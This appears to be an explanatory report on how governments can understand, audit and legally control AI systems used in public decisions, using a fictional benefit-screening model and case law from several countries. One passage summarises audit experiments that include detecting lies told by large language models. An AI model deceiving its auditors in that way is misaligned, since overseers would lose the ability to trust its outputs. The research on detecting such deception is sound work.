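# Understanding and controlling AI systems used by governments: interpretability, verification and their limits

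## What does it mean to understand and control an AI system's code?

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to select tax returns and benefit claims for checking, sort applications, search drone and satellite images, and draft official text. Many of these systems contain a learned model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers found through training on data rather than from rules that a person wrote. When ordinary software goes wrong, an investigator can ask for the source code and read the programmer's instructions. A learned model has source code too, but its output in a particular case depends mostly on the numbers. Whether a government can understand and control such a system is therefore partly a technical question about what anyone can learn from the numbers, and partly a legal and practical question about who may inspect them, replace them or switch the system off.

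### A written rule and a learned model

A fictional agency pays a housing benefit. It compares each claim with the tax authority's records and sends some claims to human reviewers, who look for overpayments. Its first system is a single written rule that flags a claim if the declared income differs from the tax record by more than 10 per cent. If the tax record shows 20,000 euros, the rule flags a claim that declares 17,600, a gap of 12 per cent, but not one that declares 18,400, a gap of 8 per cent.

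The agency's second system does the same job with a small learned model. The model takes two inputs, the income gap in per cent and the number of employers the claimant had in the past year. From these it computes two intermediate numbers and then a score:

*a* = max(0, 0.5 × gap + 1 × employers − 6)

*b* = max(0, 0.1 × gap + 1 × employers − 4)

score = 1 × *a* − 2 × *b* − 0.5

The expression "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero. If the score is above zero, the model flags the claim. For the claimant with the 12 per cent gap and one employer, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the score is 0.5, so the model flags the claim, as the rule does. If the claimant with the 8 per cent gap had three employers, *a*, *b* and the score would be the same, and the model would flag a claim that the rule would have passed. With four employers the score would be −0.1, and with two it would be −0.5, so the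 model would not flag the claim in either case. At a gap of 8 per cent, the model therefore flags only people who had exactly three employers, a criterion that no official chose.

| A reader's question | The written rule | The nine-number model |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system flag this claim? | One subtraction and one division give the answer | A few more steps of arithmetic give the answer |
| Which claims will it flag in general? | Plain at sight | Algebra or a plot can show it; a glance cannot |
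| What would spare the claimant a review? | A gap of 10 per cent or less | No single answer: a smaller gap, one employer fewer, or one more |
| Why does the line fall where it does? | Somebody chose 10 per cent and can give a reason | The formulas hold no answer; the training data may |
| Does the line catch overpayments? | The text of the rule holds no answer | The formulas hold no answer |

The last row matters when comparing the two because a rule that everyone can read may still be bad, and only a record of its outcomes would show that.

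The linear model, a simpler kind of learned model, falls between the two systems. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of predicting a salary from age and years of schooling. One number multiplies age, another multiplies schooling, and a reader can see which counts for more. The agency's model has no such direct link between an input and the score. An extra employer can raise *a*, which raises the score, and can also raise *b*, which lowers it twice as strongly. A patient clerk can still work out the result with nine numbers, but large models have billions.

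### Where the behaviour sits

The nine numbers come from training, which starts with random values. Training software runs a past claim through the formulas, compares the score with what the reviewers found, and works out for each number whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It adjusts all the numbers accordingly and moves on to the next claim, repeating this many thousands of times. Researchers call the resulting numbers the model's weights. The intermediate values *a* and *b* are activations, which exist only while the model handles one input and differ from claim to claim.

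The same procedure produces the large language models that write text. In February 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, a post with a single 200-line file that trains and runs a miniature model of this type. The model is trained on about 32,000 first names. Over 1,000 training steps, its error falls from about 3.3, the level of random guessing, to about 2.37, and it then generates plausible new names such as "karai". Given a file of city names instead, the same code produces a model that generates city names.

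Similarly, if the agency retrains its model on another year's claims, the weight of −2 might become −0.5 while the other eight stay the same. The claimant with the 8 per cent gap and four employers would then score 1.1 instead of −0.1, and the model would flag the claim. If the weights are in a separate file, as they usually are, a code reviewer comparing the two versions of the software line by line would find no difference.

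Karpathy's miniature has 4,192 weights, and he puts current large models at hundreds of billions. Reading one weight per second would take about seventy minutes for the miniature and more than 3,000 years for a hundred billion weights. A commercial service's software is also far longer than 200 lines, because it must filter training text, spread the work over thousands of chips and serve many users at once. Karpathy says none of this alters the core algorithm. Engineers wrote the extra software, and other engineers can review it in the ordinary way.

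Researchers fully understand the mathematical operations in such models and can look at every weight, which is why Rudner and Toner think the common term "black box" is not quite right. But researchers lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to the concepts that people care about, which makes it hard to explain, for example, why a model mistook a cat for a dog.

### Four things to understand

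An official who claims to understand their agency's AI system might know about the software around it, its training data and process, its internal computation, or its behaviour.

The surrounding software fetches the tax record, fills in missing fields, passes the inputs to the model and routes flagged claims to a reviewer. It can contain serious errors. If claimants declare income after tax and the tax record holds income before tax, every gap between the two figures is wrong, and a competent programmer with the code and the data formats should be able to find out why. But that programmer would still not know that people with three employers get special treatment.

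To learn where that treatment came from, the agency would need its training data and some knowledge of how it gathered them. Perhaps reviewers in past years avoided people with four or more employers because the files took too long. The data would then contain few confirmed overpayments in that group, and training would have produced weights that pass people in it. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explaining how a model uses the features of a case from explaining how training produced the model, and they found that the literature of the time largely left out the second. In their military example, an autonomous system mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its commanders will want to know which parts of the image led to the error and also what in the training caused it, since that may suggest where else the system will make the same mistake.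 However, the data alone do not determine what the model computes, because training starts from random values and two runs on the same claims can end with different weights.

Understanding the internal computation means knowing what the weights and activations do between input and output. In the small model, algebra is enough to show that *b* acts as a brake when a claimant has had several employers. For large models, this work is a research field of its own, and having the numbers is only the starting point. Sheh and Monteath remark that you can always print out all of a neural network's weights and activations. The printout is faithful to the process, but nobody could understand it well enough to use it, except on the most trivial problems.

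Behaviour is what the system does across many inputs. The agency can run 10,000 old claims through the model, count the flags and compare groups of claimants without examining the model's internal computation. It will learn how the model treats similar claims, but much less about how it treats unusual ones. Even perfect knowledge of the internal computation would not replace the count, because the number of people the model sends to review depends on how many claimants in the population have a gap of 8 per cent and three employers.

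### Four powers of control

Control is the power to decide which model runs, what it may do, when it changes and when it stops. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on much of this, though in different terms. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's risk management framework, mentions the ability to shut down, modify or intervene in systems that depart from their expected function. *Govern*, a page of NIST's playbook, adds inventories of the models in use, requirements for managing changes, and "appeal and override", under which a person can review what the system produced. NIST is revising the framework and plans to update the playbook afterwards.

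An agency can hold any one of these powers and lack the rest. Suppose it tries out models from three suppliers and chooses one, which runs on the supplier's computers. In the spring the supplier loads new weights. The agency chose a model, and it is now running a different one. (How much a buyer can do about that depends on contracts and ownership.)

Restricting a model means limiting the data it receives and the consequences of its output. An agency might let a model add claims to a reviewer's list but not suspend payments. The agency could do this even if a ministry had chosen the model and the agency had no right to alter it, because the limit is part of the surrounding software.

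Changing a model means altering its weights, its inputs or the score at which it flags a claim. A local office might be able to change a model but not stop using it, because it holds the weights and has the staff to retrain them, but national regulations require every office to keep some version running. Another agency's contract might let it stop using the system at any time and return to the 10 per cent rule, but give it no say over what the supplier does to the model in the meantime.

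Understanding a system does not give anyone these powers. If a statute fixed the 10 per cent rule, every clerk would understand it, but nobody at the agency could change it. With the learned model, the agency's director could be able to switch it off but have no way to judge when to do so. Somebody would first have to notice that the reviewers' lists had filled up with people who had three employers, and that requires at least knowledge of the model's behaviour.

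### Terms that officials and researchers use differently

Several of the terms that contracts and laws use for these ideas have more than one meaning. Researchers who study learned models mostly use "interpretability" to mean the study of how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. In NIST's guidance, the closer term is "explainability", which concerns a system's mechanisms and "how" it reached a decision. NIST uses "interpretability" for what an output means to the person who uses it, and "why" the system reached its decision. Rudner and Toner treat the two words as synonyms. An agency that ordered an "interpretable" system under NIST's definition might receive a clear sentence about what a high score implies for a claimant, whereas a researcher would expect an account of *a* and *b*.

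An explanation is a stated reason for one output, and it may not match what caused the output. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), treats accuracy as a separate principle. A system meets the report's first principle if it supplies evidence or reasons, even if they are incorrect. Suppose the agency sends a letter to the claimant with three employers and an 8 per cent gap, saying it is reviewing the claim because the declared income fell short of the tax record. The letter is an explanation, and the shortfall is real. But the model would have passed a claimant with the same shortfall and two employers, so the letter leaves out half of the cause. Sheh and Monteath warn that the recipient may be unable to tell whether an explanation came from the decision process or from a separate guess made afterwards.

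A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. "Flag suspicious claims" is too vague to be a specification, but "Never flag a claim with a gap of 5 per cent or less" is precise enough. It also fits the requirement in the *security specification* entry of NIST's official glossary that a specification be complete, precise and verifiable.

Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. The term has a loose sense and a strict one, and the official sense is the loose one. NIST's *verification* entry mostly defines it as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system fulfils its requirements. Under that definition, a supplier could run 500 claims with small gaps, see no flags and call the model verified. A list of standard definitions from the software company Squoring includes both this sense and a much stricter one from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE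 24765: "Formal proof of program correctness." This strict sense is called formal verification, and it means a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated range.

The agency's model is small enough to show the difference. Whenever the gap is 5 per cent or less, the sum inside *a* is no larger than the sum inside *b*, whatever the number of employers. So *a* is never larger than *b*, the score cannot exceed −0.5, and the model cannot flag the claim. This argument covers every possible claim in the range, whereas the supplier's test covered 500. But it applies to only one set of weights. After retraining changed −2 to −0.5, a claimant with a gap of 5 per cent and six employers scores 0.75, which violates the specification.

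The remaining two terms describe how much access an outsider has to a model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more. White-box access lets them inspect the model's weights and activations. These definitions follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which also includes the ability to train the model further in white-box access, and puts source code, training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside the box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the terms in much the same way. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access includes the source code but typically not the training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes both the training data and the whole training pipeline. NIST's *White Box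 Testing* entry uses an older sense, in which the tester knows the internal structure and implementation of whatever is under test. A contract that promised "white-box access" without further detail could therefore leave the agency with source code but no weights, or with weights but no training data. The second outcome is common with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

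An agency that runs somebody else's model usually has an intermediate level of access to it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this grey-box access and think it is the most common kind in practice. The user has its own logs, settings and records of inputs and outputs, but not the weights or the training data.

People disagree about how much the missing access matters. Google, lobbying the European Union in 2021 over its draft AI law, argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as checking inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some force for a learned model, because the source code explains so little of its behaviour, but it does not apply to weights and activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, on the grounds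 that its results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant. With the agency's model, six queries that kept the gap at 8 per cent and varied the number of employers from one to six would expose the oddity at three employers, but an auditor would first have to think of varying that number.

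Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this disagreement experimentally in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the inside of the model under audit. The first task was to estimate the difference in a model's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access did. The second task was to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input, and access to the internal layers was decisive. In the third task, detecting lies by four large language models, the first step into the internal layers mattered most. The results are a lower bound, since better audit methods might do more with the same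 access, and the classifiers in the first two tasks were closer in size to the agency's model than to a commercial language model. The results suggest that the agency should decide what it wants to check before it negotiates access. With enough queries, it could compare flag rates between two groups of claimants without internal access, but it would probably need that access to catch a supplier that passed off false outputs as the model's own.

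## What do laws and courts require of AI in public decisions?

An agency can have a legal duty to know certain things about its system, regardless of what access the supplier has agreed to give. Courts enforced such duties before agencies used learned models. Spain refused visas and entry to two Algerian nationals married to Spanish citizens solely because German authorities had entered an alert about them in a shared border database. The alert gave no reason. In 2006 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that Spain had acted unlawfully, because its officials should first have checked whether the two people posed a genuine and sufficiently serious threat. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by one of the Court's judges, connects that case to the Court's later rulings on machine learning. A score above zero is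 a similar kind of alert, and the central question in those rulings is what an official must know or check before acting on such a score.

### Systems that change their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a bill that let administrations make decisions about people by algorithm alone in more cases. Opponents took it to the Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law. They objected in particular to algorithms that revise their own rules, because an administration using one would no longer know which rules produced its decisions. The Council upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC because it allowed fully automated decisions only under rules and criteria that the administration had defined in advance.

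When the administration uses an algorithm to make a decision, it must say so in the decision and disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If disclosing them would reveal a protected secret, it may not decide by that algorithm alone. When someone appeals to the administration, officials must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics. The administration may not use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

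The most important condition for learned models is that the administration must have *maîtrise* (French for both mastery and control) of the processing and of how it changes, so that it can explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the processing to them. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's checking and approval cannot be the sole basis for an individual decision.

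Suppose the housing agency let its model suspend payments without a human reviewer. If the software retrained itself every night and loaded the new weights before anyone reviewed them, the agency would break the French rule. If staff retrained the model once a year, tested the new version and approved it, the ban would not apply. The agency would still have to explain the model in detail, which it could do because the model has only nine numbers. The Council did not say how much detail would be enough for a model with billions of fixed weights that nobody can explain in words.

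The CJEU faced a similar question in 2022, in case C-817/19. Under an EU directive, airlines send passengers' booking data to national police units. The police compare the data with databases of wanted persons and with "pre-determined criteria" (profiles of suspicious travel). A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive. The Court left the directive in force but read it narrowly. According to its press release, *The Court considers that respect for fundamental rights requires that the powers* (2022), police units may not use machine learning that can modify the assessment process, the criteria or their weighting "without human intervention or review". The judgment, as quoted by Biltgen, adds that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match, which could deprive people of an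 effective remedy in court.

Lawyers disagree about which systems this excludes. On a narrow reading, it excludes only systems that change themselves while in use, so a model with fixed weights that officials have approved would pass. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the passage as a limit on using self-learning algorithms to develop the criteria in the first place, which could also exclude a model that the police trained once and then froze. The legal scholar Janneke Gerards, in Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), calls the passage "rather ambiguous". In her view, the Court seems to allow machine learning only under very strict conditions and to prefer that people set the criteria, or at least apply or check them. The narrow reading fits the Court's wording better, but the Court's concern about opacity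 applies just as much to a frozen model, because freezing the weights does not make them easier to understand.

The Court also considered that in 2018 and 2019, five out of six people whom the existing system flagged automatically were false matches. If the housing agency's model performed equally badly, 500 of every 600 flagged claims would be sound. The Court therefore made the system's lawfulness depend mainly on the individual check that follows a match. A person must carry out this check using clear and objective criteria, the authorities must keep records, and the reviewer's result must take precedence over the automated one. The passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court. The judges must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them, and so must the passenger, except where state security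 is at stake. The Court had set similar conditions for the automated analysis of phone and internet records in its 2020 ruling in *La Quadrature du Net*.

Gerards thinks the procedural safeguards matter more than the human check. Officials who build profiles from experience can stereotype people too, and she doubts their profiles would produce fewer errors or be easier to inspect. The Court's solution depends on reviewers who are willing and able to disagree with the system, and the Court's press release contains no evidence on whether they are.

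In Germany, the dispute was about how much a statute must settle before the police may analyse data at all. Hesse, which used software from the American company Palantir to search police records, and Hamburg had comparable provisions on automated analysis. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) announced that both were unconstitutional. According to the headnotes of the judgment, the court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), such analysis interferes with the rights of everyone whose data it processes, and how serious the interference is depends partly on how the police collected the data. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) reported the main practical condition, that police should use the technology only where there is an "identifiable danger".

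Hesse's software was an ordinary algorithm, but the statute was loose enough to permit AI. *Artificial intelligence in court*, from bidt, explains that the judges therefore set their standards assuming the police would use AI. They considered the method of analysis as well as the data, and treated self-learning systems as more serious because officials may be unable to trace how such a system reached its result. A ministry that wants its police to use a learned model would be unwise to rely on a broad power that parliament wrote for simpler software.

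### Secret formulas and unreadable ones

A system can also be opaque because its supplier keeps the formula secret. A judge in La Crosse, Wisconsin, consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, before sending Eric Loomis to prison. Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2016), argued on appeal that his client could not challenge the tool's scientific validity because it was proprietary, and that the tool improperly took gender into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected the challenge in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) because Loomis had been able to check the answers and records that went into the score, and the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence.

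The court restricted how judges may use the scores. According to passages reproduced in the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), a judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treat them as the determining factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report with a COMPAS score must also include a written list of the tool's limitations. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a problem, since the lawyers on both sides could answer few of the judges' questions about how it worked.

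Under this approach, the housing agency could use a model that it cannot explain, as long as any reviewer who reclaims a payment gives reasons that would justify the decision without the model's score. This does little for a claimant who objects to being selected by the model in the first place.

In judgment 2270 of April 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, did not object to automation as such but required that the rule inside an algorithm be knowable. The case concerned an education ministry algorithm that assigned teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them to distant provinces without regard to their preferences. The court held that it and the teachers must be able to find out who had written the rule, how they had arrived at it, which data it used and how it set priorities. The ministry also had to explain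 how the technical formula translated into the underlying legal rule. Desantis (2019), in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, ties the requirement that the rule be knowable to the algorithm's status as an administrative act in computer form. Nicotra and Varone (2019) ask in their commentary whether the size and complexity of such a procedure can justify handing it to an impersonal mechanism that cannot weigh individual cases.

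In judgment 8472 of December 2019, on another of the ministry's algorithms, the same court held that suppliers cannot rely on commercial secrecy, because a company that supplies a tool for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo* summarises two further principles from the judgment. A person significantly affected by a decision has a right not to have it rest on automated processing alone, and whoever runs the system must use suitable mathematical or statistical procedures and take steps to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

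The requirement to translate a formula into a legal rule suits a program that carries out a ministry's written policy. The housing agency could hand over all nine numbers in its learned model and explain in plain Italian that, at a gap of 8 per cent, the model flags people who had exactly three employers. That would describe what the model computes, but no official ever decided that three employers should matter, so the agency could not point to a legal rule behind the formula. An Italian judge who took the 2019 standard literally might find the small model unlawful because the agency's own explanation showed that there was no such rule.

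The CJEU took a different approach to explanation in case C-203/22, summarised in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even indicated that her credit standing was very good. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what that phrase required.

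The Court ruled that the woman had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm could not meet this requirement by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also could not refuse by claiming that the process was too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

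The housing agency could write a letter of that kind. Suppose a claimant declared 18,400 euros against a tax record of 20,000 and had three employers. The model's formulas give a score of zero at a gap of 7 per cent, and it flags only scores above zero. The agency could write that she would have avoided review if she had declared 18,600 euros or more, or had worked for two employers or four. This would be true, and it would give her something to contest, because she could ask why four employers should look safer than three. An official with only black-box access could draft the letter by rerunning the model with altered inputs, without knowing anything about *a* and *b*.

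For a model with hundreds of inputs, such a letter could list only a few of the changes that would have mattered, and the agency would have to choose which ones. The word "actually" in the ruling implies that the account must match what the system did. The Court did not examine the empirical question of whether current methods can guarantee this for a large model.

The Court held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever a business secret was at stake. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* criticises the judgment for keeping the formula itself from consumers, since experts could have used it to audit the score and write simpler explanations for everyone else. The criticism has some force,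 because an explanation of one person's score reveals little about how a system treats groups. An authority or judge can still obtain the formula, but only if somebody has brought a complaint.

Most of these rights apply when a machine decides by itself, so an agency might argue that its model only flags claims and its staff decide. The CJEU limited that argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A court could likewise treat the housing agency's flag as the decision if reviewers confirmed nearly every flag and stopped the payment. It probably would not if they examined each claim afresh and cleared most of them, although a long delay in payment might itself affect the claimant enough for the flag to count as a decision.

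### Duties to document, to give reasons and to oversee

Governments have also written general rules for AI in public administration, which impose different kinds of duties. A duty to document requires an agency or its supplier to keep or publish records, such as test results or a risk assessment. A duty to give reasons requires the agency to explain to the person affected the decision in their own case. A duty to oversee requires somebody to monitor the system and have the power to overrule it. The housing agency could fulfil any one of these duties and fail the others. For example, it might keep detailed records on its model but send claimants no reasons, or employ reviewers who overrule the model without having seen those records.

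The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains all three. It classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The housing agency's model very probably belongs in that class. The Act makes an exception for some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not for those that profile people.

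Article 13 requires the developer to make such a system transparent enough for the agency to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep the system's logs and tell people that it is using the system on them. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right at issue in the Austrian case, this right also covers decisions that an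 official makes based on the system's output.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems of this type. Public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in use. The starting date of Article 86 is open to argument. It is in a different chapter from the other four articles, and the European Commission's proposal for the delay did not list it, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the delay covers the article that defines them. In the meantime, claimants in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and their national administrative law.

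Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. At the upper two levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to explain in plain language how and why they reached a decision, including the principal factors, and it reserves the government's right to access and test a supplier's proprietary components. Australia's AI technical standard, published by the Digital Transformation Agency in 2025, covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. It deals mostly with records, testing and monitoring, and calls for explainability suited to the use.

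In the United States, three memoranda from the White House budget office bind civilian federal agencies. M-25-21, of April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to introduce testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight and a route of appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. M-25-22 covers AI purchasing. M-26-04, of December 2025, implements a presidential order requiring large language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain vendor documents such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, system or data. Under the order, the memorandum had to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights.

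| Rule | Documents | Reasons for the person affected | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Instructions for use, logs, rights assessment | System's role and main elements of the decision | Trained staff who can override or stop the system |
| Canada's directive | Published impact assessment | How and why, with the principal factors | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels |
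| Australia's technical standard | Records at each stage of the system's life | Explainability suited to the use | Monitoring, with means to intervene |
| US M-25-21 | Test results, impact assessment | Appeal, but no duty as explicit as Canada's | Trained operators and human intervention |
| US M-25-22 | Contract terms | None | None of its own |
| US M-26-04 | Vendor's policies and model information | None | A channel for users to report problems |

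None of these rules obliges an agency to understand how a model's weights produce its output. The wording of Article 14 of the AI Act comes close, since it requires overseers to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, but they could learn those from test results. The developer's technical file must describe the system's general logic and main design choices. Under Annex VII, an outside assessor may inspect a trained model and its parameters if all other reasonable means of checking it have failed, but the Act lets developers of benefit systems do their own assessments. Article 74 lets a supervisory authority request the source code but does not mention weights.

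This omission is defensible. A duty to explain the internal computation of a large model would in practice be a ban, because nobody can yet do so in full, and a legislature that wanted a ban could say so openly. Documentation and oversight duties also cover the surrounding software and the staff, where many errors start. But an agency can comply with every rule in the table and still not know that its model singles out people with three employers. A claimant wouldn't find out either, unless the explanation happened to include it.

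### What agencies do in practice

Legal duties are of little use to a claimant if agencies ignore them or only appear to fulfil them. The Austrian phone customer won a final ruling in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information. She then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the firm had done enough, although the firm had told her nothing further since the ruling. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after she first won.

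Since 2024, an Australian government policy has required most federal agencies to publish an AI transparency statement that explains in plain language how they use AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026), Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 agencies in November 2025. They found statements from 101, so the other 72, about two in five, had not visibly complied. They counted only pages with a title close to the official one, so they may have missed a few agencies that published the same information under another name.

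The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but hard to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, a typical one requires some college education to understand. The researchers also used the language model GPT-5 to score each statement on four features of plain language, and the average was 1.55 out of 4. A human expert who re-scored ten of the statements mostly agreed with the model's scores. Other documents from the same departments scored only slightly higher, at 1.84, so the problem seems to be common to government writing in general.

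Every statement refers to compliance with regulations, and 92 per cent mention monitoring, but only 74 per cent discuss effects on the public and 41 per cent define what the agency means by AI. Agencies that deal with vulnerable people tend to describe what they do not use AI for. Services Australia, which pays most of the country's benefits, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that a person makes the final decision. Pan and colleagues found many such assurances in the social services but little about how the oversight works, such as what procedure reviewers follow or how often they intervene. A reader also cannot tell from such a statement how long a reviewer spends on each case.

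Some smaller bodies also depend on a larger department for their computing and refer to its policies, so a member of the public may have to read two statements to learn about one system. A more serious gap comes from the definition of AI. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, because that software does not infer how to produce its outputs. Pan and colleagues point out that this treats rules that experts wrote the same as rules that software derived from data and the agency then froze. The housing agency could print its model's results as a table, with income gaps down the side and numbers of employers across the top, and have a simple program look up each claim. The program would flag the same people, but under that definition the agency could leave it out of its transparency statement.

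## Could governments use only systems whose rules can be read?

Nobody at the agency could justify the contents of a table printed from a learned model, even though it looks like ordinary rules. The agency could instead train a model that consists of a few short rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should do this whenever a decision can seriously harm someone, rather than build unreadable models and explain them afterwards.

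Such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the original. She argues that it must be wrong in some cases, because a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it misdescribes one case in ten.

Rudin rejects the usual defence of unreadable models, that they are more accurate, for data that come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age, income or number of arrests. She helped predict failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Her team gained much more by reading the models, which helped them find and correct faults in the data.

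### Points and rule lists

A scoring system is a readable type of model that adds up a few small whole numbers. An example in Rudin's paper predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It uses five facts about age and past arrests, each of which adds or subtracts one point. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9 per cent, and a total of 4 means 95.3 per cent. Doctors have written such systems by hand for decades, but software chose the facts and points in this one from data.

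A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a program called CORELS that finds the best list for a given set of data. It looks for the lowest value of

share of past cases misjudged + penalty × number of rules

The penalty keeps the list short. If it is 0.01, adding a rule improves the list's score only if the rule corrects more than 1 per cent of all cases. CORELS abandons an unfinished list once it can prove that no way of extending it would beat the best list found so far. When no lists remain to try, typically within about ten minutes, it has proved that its list is the best of its kind for those data and that penalty.

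Suppose reviewers have checked 1,000 of the housing agency's past claims and found overpayments in 220. The table shows what happens as the agency adds rules one at a time.

| Rules in the list | Claims the added rule flags | Overpaid among them | Claims misjudged in total | Value at penalty 0.01 | Value at penalty 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, pass every claim | 0 | 0 | 220 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
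| Flag gaps over 20 per cent | 100 | 80 | 160 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| Also flag gaps over 10 per cent with three or more employers | 60 | 45 | 130 | 0.150 | 0.140 |
| Also flag anyone left with exactly three employers | 20 | 14 | 122 | 0.152 | 0.137 |

At a penalty of 0.01, the best of these lists has two rules. It leaves out the odd treatment of people with three employers, because including it would correct only eight claims in 1,000. At a penalty of 0.005, the best list includes it, but as a line of plain text that an official has to read and approve before it affects any claimant.

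The method treats a missed overpayment and a needless review as equally bad, which the agency may not want. The agency's old 10 per cent rule would flag 400 of these claims, of which 185 were overpaid. It would misjudge 250 claims in all, more than if the agency checked nobody. But it would catch 60 more overpayments than the two-rule list, with 180 more needless reviews, so an agency that would accept more than three needless reviews to catch one overpayment should keep the old rule. Angelino and colleagues say that their lists only predict, and that policy must also take into account the harm from each kind of error.

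### The comparison with COMPAS

Their best-known test compared CORELS with COMPAS, the risk score in the Loomis case. Using records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced a list that predicts a new offence within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no new offence for everyone else. In ten rounds of testing on records not used to build the lists, CORELS was right 66.5 per cent of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0 per cent. Results varied by almost two points from round to round, so the two were about equally accurate. A list of two rules that left out the defendant's sex did about as well.

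A comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence about learned models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. However, Angelino and colleagues also ran standard machine learning methods on the same records, including random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read. Again, they found no significant difference in accuracy between these methods and the readable rules.

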